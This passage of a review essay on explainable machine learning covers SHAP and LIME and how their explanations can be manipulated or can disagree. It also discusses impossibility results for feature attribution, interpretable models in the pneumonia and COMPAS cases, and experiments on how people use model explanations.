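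Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both the observational and interventional definitions of SHAP as answers to different questions. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, yet observational SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. They think this could help people detect a model that depends on an excluded trait through its proxies, although they note that a simple analysis of correlations can too. For a refused loan applicant, they recommend the interventional definition. In a test on data from an online lender, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking.

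That division of labour is sensible, but the auditor still has to decide what "using" race means before running the software. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes that choice as controversial. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes another response, which is to give credit to groups of correlated features. In the example, A and B together get 0.5 under either definition. This removes the disagreement but leaves the auditor without an answer about race in particular.

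### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Researchers can also take a trained model and destroy what it has learned, instead of building a new one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, one layer after another, starting from the output. A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change greatly when this is done. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but could only guess the labels of new images.

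Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, changed in both tests. So did the maps from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, and a combination of it with GradCAM gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. In the maps from integrated gradients, a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and a viewer could easily miss that the maps now differed from the original on which pixels counted for the classification and which against.

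*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made these tests harder to interpret by showing that their results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map scored 0.963 out of 1 for similarity after full randomisation, but the most highlighted tenth of the image overlapped with the original by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a method whose maps scored about 0.99 and 1.00 on two similarity measures after randomisation, but around 0.5 on a third, SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the image's structure survives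 randomisation. So a high similarity score is no longer enough to dismiss a method. But the original warning still holds, because a map can look convincing and contain little information about the network.

### Classifiers in disguise

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) studied deliberate deception, which the sanity checks do not involve. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, they tested whether a company could hide a biased model from a regulator who relies on explanations. They began with classifiers that were as biased as possible. One used only race to rate 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data, another used only racial composition to rate 1,994 communities for violent crime, and a third used only sex to rate 1,000 German loan applicants.

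SHAP, like LIME, runs the model on altered copies of a person's data, many of which don't resemble any real person's data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these unrealistic copies. Their disguised classifier applied the biased rule to data that looked real and a harmless rule to data that looked artificial. In most versions, the harmless rule depended on one or two decoy features unrelated to race.

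When the harmless rule used a single decoy feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in the COMPAS and communities data and for 91 per cent of the German applicants. In one COMPAS case, race had a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 afterwards. The same disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's ranking in 84 to 100 per cent of cases. With two decoys, it did so in only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of communities. The classifiers built to fool SHAP matched the original biased decisions in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases, while those built to fool LIME matched them every time.

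Researchers have proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but the weakness is general. Günther and colleagues cite 2025 work showing that SHAP can still be manipulated, and earlier work in which an adversary trained models to have unstable counterfactual explanations. Making the altered copies more realistic would make them harder to detect. It would also move SHAP towards the observational definition, under which features the model never uses can receive credit.

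### When methods disagree

Practitioners may get conflicting explanations even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. They compared six attribution methods on four tasks, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

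Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to unstated choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the method compares the prediction with. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind each. Their account explains the conflict, but a bank could still run six methods and report only the one it preferred.

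Schuster and Boge defend agreement between methods as a criterion for trusting an explanation, but add that all the methods may be wrong together, so each must first give consistent results on its own. The disguised classifiers show why agreement is not enough. LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial inputs, and both could miss the fault in a classifier that recognises both kinds of input.

Explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. For example, two equally good models may differ only in the random seed, yet one relies more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the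 debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so it has to be wrong about one of them or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes rankings flip less than 1 per cent of the time and ranks interchangeable features as tied. This helps an auditor who wants to know what the training data support. It helps an applicant less, because the bank refused her with one particular model. If that model relied on income, an average in which income and the debt ratio tie does not describe her refusal. They also conclude that whether a SHAP audit finds proxy discrimination can depend on the random seed. This matters most if the auditor examines one version of the model and the bank later uses another.

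### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only an attribution can infer how the model would respond to a change in an input. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

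Suppose a bank's model predicts risk from income alone, and an applicant's score is 0.794 when the average is 0.300. Completeness fixes the attribution for income at 0.494, the difference between the two. The applicant wants to know whether earning a little more would lower her score. Two models could both give her 0.794 and have an average of 0.300, even though earning more would lower her score in one and raise it in the other. The attribution is the same in both, so she can't use it to find out which would happen. The same problem arises in models with many inputs if the attribution method is also linear.

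Take any rule for deciding from the attribution alone whether more income would help. Let its sensitivity be its lowest chance of answering yes among all models in which more income helps, and its specificity its lowest chance of answering no among all the others. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 1. The result holds for any class of models that includes simple bent lines, as neural networks do, provided some people in the comparison data have values far from the applicant's.

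The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that SHAP is wrong about any particular model. Someone who knows that a model is linear can read its behaviour from the attributions. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not show that the two properties are incompatible, contrary to Caraker and colleagues' description. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's weights need not add up to any particular total.

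Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

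They propose testing the model directly by running it on many slightly changed inputs. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which the output is sensitive to a 5 per cent change, with no false alarms. A bank or a regulator with full access could easily do that many runs, but an applicant might be allowed only a few.

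Work from 2025 has extended the negative result. Günther and colleagues report that they and others have since shown that attributions for single predictions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and that even a correct counterfactual can reveal almost nothing about an arbitrarily complex model. They also found that stating the region where an explanation holds partly solves this problem.

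### Narrower questions and explanation cards

Defenders of these methods can accept all these results and reply that the methods do what they are defined to do. Interventional SHAP divides an existing output among the input features rather than predicting what would happen if the applicant earned more. On this view, people are misusing the numbers and should be told what they mean.

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an explanation card to each explanation, stating which conclusions a reader may draw from it. In their sample card for a loan, an applicant learns that she would have been approved with 100 Deutschmarks in savings. The card adds that this holds only while she has no checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants could alter the decision. Without the card, she might save the money but also open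 a checking account, and be refused again. After reading the card, she might also reasonably ask why a checking account should count against her.

The card for SHAP deals with a subtler mistake. A doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for heart disease and that the values are higher for older patients. The doctor infers that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, the prediction falls with age, because changing the patient's age also changes the SHAP values of the other inputs. To make the card, they vary the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and plot the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to predict the effect of age.

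The cards address the criticism that users cannot know when an explanation applies, using results from running the model, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, and they admit that the SHAP card is rather technical. The cards also depend on an honest provider, because a lender that disguised its classifier would fill in its own cards.

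### Explanations as proof of fairness

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods structurally cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. The tests support this claim for explanations that show no sign of bias. If race has an attribution of zero, the model may ignore race, but it may also use a proxy for it, respond to race in ways that cancel out, or behave differently on artificial inputs.

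A non-zero attribution can prove more if it comes from interventional SHAP, computed exactly. This method gives a feature credit only if changing that feature changed the output for some combination of inputs. An auditor who finds credit for race has therefore shown that the model uses race, though possibly only for combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Observational SHAP does not justify this conclusion, as the case of body mass index shows.

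The simplest way to expose the disguised COMPAS classifier would have been to compare its ratings by race, which requires no explanations. The version built to fool LIME rated every African American defendant in the test data as high risk, and no one else. No detector of artificial inputs can hide this disparity, because the comparison uses real defendants. If the classifier treated them fairly to pass the test, it would no longer be discriminating. Changing only the race on a real person's record and running the model again is less reliable, because the detector may flag the altered record as artificial.

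An auditor cannot tell from outcomes alone whether a disparity comes from race itself, a proxy for race, or a factor the lender may legitimately consider. An explanation can suggest which inputs to examine, but the auditor also needs evidence about cause and effect outside the model to tell a proxy from a legitimate factor.

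## Comparisons of simple and opaque models

An auditor would have much less to work out if the lender used a model that people could read. If that model predicted as well as the opaque one, there would be no reason to use the opaque one, and so no need to explain it. Vredenburgh's argument implies a ban on opaque models in the most serious cases, which would then have few drawbacks. Researchers can measure the difference in accuracy by training both kinds of model on the same data.

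### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a project based in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of dying that doctors could treat them at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from 78 American hospitals and tested them on another 4,352. The data covered 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure and existing illnesses. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. One model was a formula with nine variables and ten parameters, while the neural network used all 46 variables and about 600 parameters.

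Cooper and colleagues took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. Whether they took the safest 10 per cent or the safest 60 per cent, the error rates of the eight models were within one percentage point of each other. They calculated that distinguishing any of the other models from logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs, would take about 450,000 patients on average.

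The neural networks did better on another measure, AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks scored 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the data described above, the networks' lead was only about 0.02. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

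The reason was a rule learned by a different method. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described a program that learned if-then rules, such as that a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is at high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned a surprising rule from one of the pneumonia datasets, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

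Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without that treatment, they would have been at much higher risk. If a hospital had treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home, it would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to stay.

Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing the negative weight for asthma to zero or a positive number. They assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too, and they knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatics. But they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them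 home.

### Repairing a model that people can read

Two decades later, Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to the data with a newer kind of interpretable model. A generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, calculates

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Each *fⱼ* is a curve showing how many points one variable adds to or subtracts from the risk score, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map showing the same for a pair of variables. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The pneumonia model had 56 of these curves and heat maps, which a doctor could look through one by one.

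Caruana and colleagues compared it with other models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Model | Type | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Additive | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without interactions | Additive | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Additive with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
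| Random forest | Many trees combined | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | Many trees combined | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M did at least as well as the opaque models on pneumonia and almost exactly matched the best of them on readmission. The old neural network scored 0.02 higher than logistic regression, which would put it at roughly 0.86, about level with the GA2M.

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, probably because patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the database entered every normal rate as zero.

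A doctor can remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the 2017 talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana insists on keeping suspect variables in the model during training. If the researchers had left asthma out, related variables such as wheezing might have absorbed some of its effect, and the error would have been harder to find. A doctor who redraws the asthma term has to use medical judgement to decide how high to set it, because the data contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to estimate it.

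The readmission model is a less convincing example of an interpretable model. It has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues admit that experts cannot examine so many carefully. They instead sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk. This faithfully explains a single prediction, but nobody can follow the whole model, and a dangerous pattern could go unnoticed.

### Would testing have found the fault?

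Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma problem. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so rating them as low risk improved a model's score, and correcting the fault would probably have lowered it. Caruana says in his talk that even an AUC of 0.95 on a million patients would not make a model safe to use. The hospital needed to know who would die without the usual care. Caruana adds that the uncorrected pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know who will die given that care.

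The researchers knew about this gap without reading any model. Ambrosino et al. and Cooper et al. both warned that the data covered only hospital patients. To use the predictions, doctors had to assume that anyone with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. Both teams planned to use data on patients treated at home, and Cooper et al. suggested a trial that would show the model's advice to only some doctors, chosen at random. Such a trial might have revealed the harm to asthmatics, but possibly only after some had died, and the average result for all patients could have concealed it.

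Simpler checks could also have revealed the fault. A table of death rates for each variable would have shown, without any model, that asthmatics died less often. Someone could also have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and seen whether the neural network's output fell. Testing each of the 46 variables this way takes 46 comparisons, and testing every pair takes 1,035. So the study is good evidence that accuracy on held-out data can't establish safety, but it does not show that only an interpretable model could have revealed the fault.

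The rules exposed the asthma problem without anyone having to suspect it beforehand, but only because someone reading them knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The project had several readable models and still missed the problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease, which suggests that reading a model does not reliably reveal every fault.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, she writes, it could replace the model. If it matches only 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which. Counterfactual explanations can escape this dilemma because they can be exactly true, but Rudin's more important claim is that people can usually avoid it by building interpretable models.

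Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful variables, once analysts have prepared the data properly. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. Comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out this benefit, although an opaque model can also be trained on the corrected data.

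Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, which was already at the centre of a dispute over racial bias. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, presents a short list of rules trained on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else.

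The algorithm behind it, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards many at once. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.35. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 36 per cent of all defendants, adding more rules cannot bring its total below 0.35, so CORELS can ignore every list that begins with those two rules. When the search finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on the training data. Without such a proof, a poor result could mean either that no good list exists or that the software failed to find it.

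On average, the rule list classified about 66.5 per cent of test cases correctly, and COMPAS about 66.0 per cent. The figures come from one county's records for 2013 and 2014 and do not describe the best models available now. They were still embarrassing for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent for the three facts the rule list needs.

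However, COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues' rule lists provide more relevant evidence because they also matched random forests, which are complex, on the same data. Matching COMPAS does not make the rule list fit for use in court, since both make wrong predictions for about a third of defendants. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on these lists, which do not establish causes or account for the relative harms of a false alarm and a missed offence.

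Rudin proposes that nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. This seems easier to defend, because regulators could see how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using an interpretable model and decide whether to accept the loss. Under either rule, someone would need to check that the organisation had seriously tried to build an interpretable model, since a company selling an opaque one has an incentive to do this badly.

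### Why a simple model may exist

There is also a general reason to expect a good interpretable model to exist. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and Rudin reasons that when there are many, at least one is probably simple. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. One definition includes every model whose error rate is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best one, where ε is a small tolerance such as 0.01. Having many such models also produces predictive multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models make conflicting predictions for the same case.

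The argument is most plausible where nobody can predict very well. Suppose the best model makes 3,400 mistakes about 10,000 defendants. If the tolerance is 1 per cent of the best model's mistakes, another model can make 34 more and still belong to the set. In recognising handwritten digits, the best model might make only 100 mistakes. Another model could then make just one more, which leaves a simple model much less room for error.

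Even a large set of models may not contain a simple one of the kind sought. Caruana's talk gives the example of parity, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of inputs are switched on. With ten inputs, knowing nine of them reveals nothing about the output, so a GA2M, which considers at most two at a time, could do no better than guess. Yet people can easily understand the rule "count the inputs that are on and check whether the total is odd". Whether researchers find an accurate interpretable model can therefore depend on which forms of model they try.

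Some tasks may lack good interpretable models partly because people haven't tried hard enough to build them. Rudin complains that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability discourages people from trying, and Leblanc adds that restricting a model's form usually makes it harder to train. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reports that publications on explainable machine learning have outnumbered those on interpretable machine learning since 2022.

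### Images, text and language models

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables whose columns are meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel means almost nothing, and a list of rules about pixel values would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that researchers can make image networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy, for example by having them classify images by comparing them with similar cases. Such a network may be easier to question, but people still can't follow all of its calculations, so it remains opaque in the sense used here.

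No interpretable substitute for large language models is known. A short set of rules can sort defendants into two groups, but nobody has written one that can summarise a contract or debug a program. Rudin's proposed ban covers only tasks with an equally accurate interpretable alternative, so it would not apply to most uses of language models. It could still apply when an institution uses a language model for a narrow decision, such as scoring loan applications, that a simpler model could make from a table of data.

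### Misreading a simple model

People can follow every step of a model and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give almost exactly the same regression line. One is a loose cloud of points around the line, another follows a smooth curve, and in the other two a single outlier distorts the line. Someone who saw only the formula could not tell which dataset it came from, or whether a straight line was a sensible choice.

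The asthma rule could also lead people to conclude, mistakenly, that asthma protects against pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations and may change if the model is retrained with a variable added or removed. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement or a change in health insurance, and the second a difference in how doctors treat the very old, but either could be an accident of the data. An interpretable model shows exactly how it uses a patient's age, but not why age is related to death in the records.

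An applicant seeking recourse can see from a points score exactly how to reach the required total, but not whether doing so would make her more likely to repay.

### Mixing simple and opaque models

Some researchers combine simple and opaque models to avoid choosing between them. A hybrid interpretable model applies simple rules to some cases and sends the rest to an opaque model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example trained on the COMPAS data. Its rules predict that people aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes will not reoffend, and that people aged 24 to 30 with more than five will. A random forest makes the predictions for everyone else.

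Jabbar Zare and colleagues note that hybrid models are typically less accurate when their rules cover more of the cases. This suggests that interpretability still lowers accuracy on these tasks, even with tabular data. But the rules could combine at most two conditions, and the software had only five minutes to find each set of rules. Interpretable models with fewer restrictions might do better, as the GA2M did on pneumonia.

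The paper is mainly about who gets an interpretable decision. In the example, a defendant under 24 always goes to the random forest, whatever their record. Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculate the share of each group that the rules cover, and measure inequality as the gap between the highest and lowest shares. They trained thousands of hybrids with four methods on three datasets about reoffending, income and employment. In several cases the gap approached 1, meaning that the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. The gap was usually widest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method, African American defendants in the COMPAS data were generally less likely than other groups to get an interpretable decision.

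Hybrid models with nearly the same accuracy often sent different people to the opaque part, so whether a defendant could read the rule applied to them might depend on which of these models the court happened to use.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues then changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than five percentage points in the training data. This greatly reduced the gap on new cases, with little effect on accuracy and only slightly longer lists of rules. In many settings it also made the predictions fairer by standard measures, but it did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. A defendant covered by the rules can read them, but anyone whose case still goes to the random forest needs a post-hoc explanation or some other way to challenge the result.

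## Experiments and surveys on people who receive explanations

People who can read a model's rules may still not notice that the rules treat them unfairly, so experiments are needed to learn what people do with explanations. The results depend on what researchers measure. A loan officer who sees an explanation with each of a model's recommendations may trust the model more. She may understand it better, meaning that she can better predict what it will recommend for the next applicant. She may also make better decisions, approving more people who will repay and fewer who won't, or get better at noticing when the model is wrong. Studies often merge these four outcomes, but they can conflict. If an explanation increases her trust without helping her notice errors, she will make worse decisions when the model is wrong.

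### Clinicians and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

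The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on two vignettes they assessed without help. They then saw a model's ratings while assessing six more patients. Three of the ratings came from reasonably accurate models and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps of the X-rays as well, while the other 231 saw only the ratings. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaided level, in percentage points.

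| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models worsened clinicians' performance far more than the accurate models improved it, and the heatmaps did not undo the harm. Among clinicians using the biased models, those who saw heatmaps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect of the heatmaps could be slightly harmful or could make up nearly two thirds of the loss.

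When the model was estimating age, the heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density falls as people get older, and areas outside the lungs that have nothing to do with pneumonia. Despite this warning, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that a heatmap can show which part of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. A clinician who notices a bright patch over the collarbone has to guess that the model is using it to estimate age.

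The experiment is also evidence about whether explanations help people notice unfair decisions, since a model that diagnoses pneumonia from age alone treats older patients unfairly. It is a hard test because each clinician saw only three biased ratings and, unlike an auditor, could not compare how the model treated many older and younger patients. It also measured only the clinicians' diagnoses, so some may have doubted the model and still let its rating influence them.

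The clinicians took part in 2022 and early 2023, and later research has not overturned the result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent with heatmaps as well. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

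The same review also found mixed effects on trust, which rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. A fall in trust can be a good result. In two of the studies, clinicians trusted the model less when it explained wrong advice, as they should if explanations are to protect patients.

### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a model they can read, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of those given a model could see its weights, and the other half could not. The model's predictions were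 practically the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, so they understood it better. But they did not follow its advice more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

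The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights could have worked out why, yet they stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

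Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in earlier experiments. In the fourth, a line of text pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Critics of explanation recommend a similar remedy, software that flags unfamiliar inputs.

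These results qualify the case for interpretable models but do not contradict the pneumonia study. Caruana and colleagues read their model's curves in advance, as medical experts looking for faults, while the people pricing apartments had to work out the model as they judged a case. A readable model may be more useful to people who check it before use than to people who use it to judge individual cases.

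### Explanations and teamwork

People and a model can in principle do better together than either would alone, if each corrects the other's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies claiming a benefit from explanations had not found this. In one study of fake hotel reviews, seeing the model's prediction with an explanation raised people's accuracy from 51 to 75 per cent, but the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

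Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model performed about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some workers saw the model's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words chosen by LIME or a human expert. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

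Teams of a person and a model were more accurate than either alone when people saw the model's confidence scores but no explanations. On beer reviews, these teams were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the model and 82 per cent for unaided people. With explanations, teams were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, people corrected more of the model's mistakes when they saw explanations. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy.

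On the logic questions, 63 per cent of workers who saw arguments for one or two answers, depending on the model's confidence, said the assistance was useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only confidence scores. The first group was no more accurate, so a survey of satisfaction alone would have made the explanations look successful.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies, drawn from 27 articles, in which people chose between set categories. People who saw a prediction with an explanation did better than people without any help, by 0.52 standard deviations. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the prediction alone. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this second difference would be less than one percentage point.

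Even this estimate may be too high. The added benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias. In those with the lowest risk, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly from one another.

Small effects like these are hard to detect. At the usual significance level, a comparison of two groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. A recent radiology trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, divided 101 physicians among four groups of 23 to 30. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Some of the disagreement between medical studies may therefore be due to chance.

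### Learning from feedback

Explanations might help more if people could find out when an explanation was misleading. MIT Sloan reports that in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of them.

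When people received explanations but no feedback, a person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the credible interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the model is. This hypothesis is sensible, because a loan officer who reads that a model relied on income learns little about whether it should have until she sees which borrowers repay.

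However, no study in the analysis had assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every case, and teams of a person and the model did better than either alone, but they did so just as well without explanations. The teams' success may have been due more to the close match in ability between the people and the model than to the feedback.

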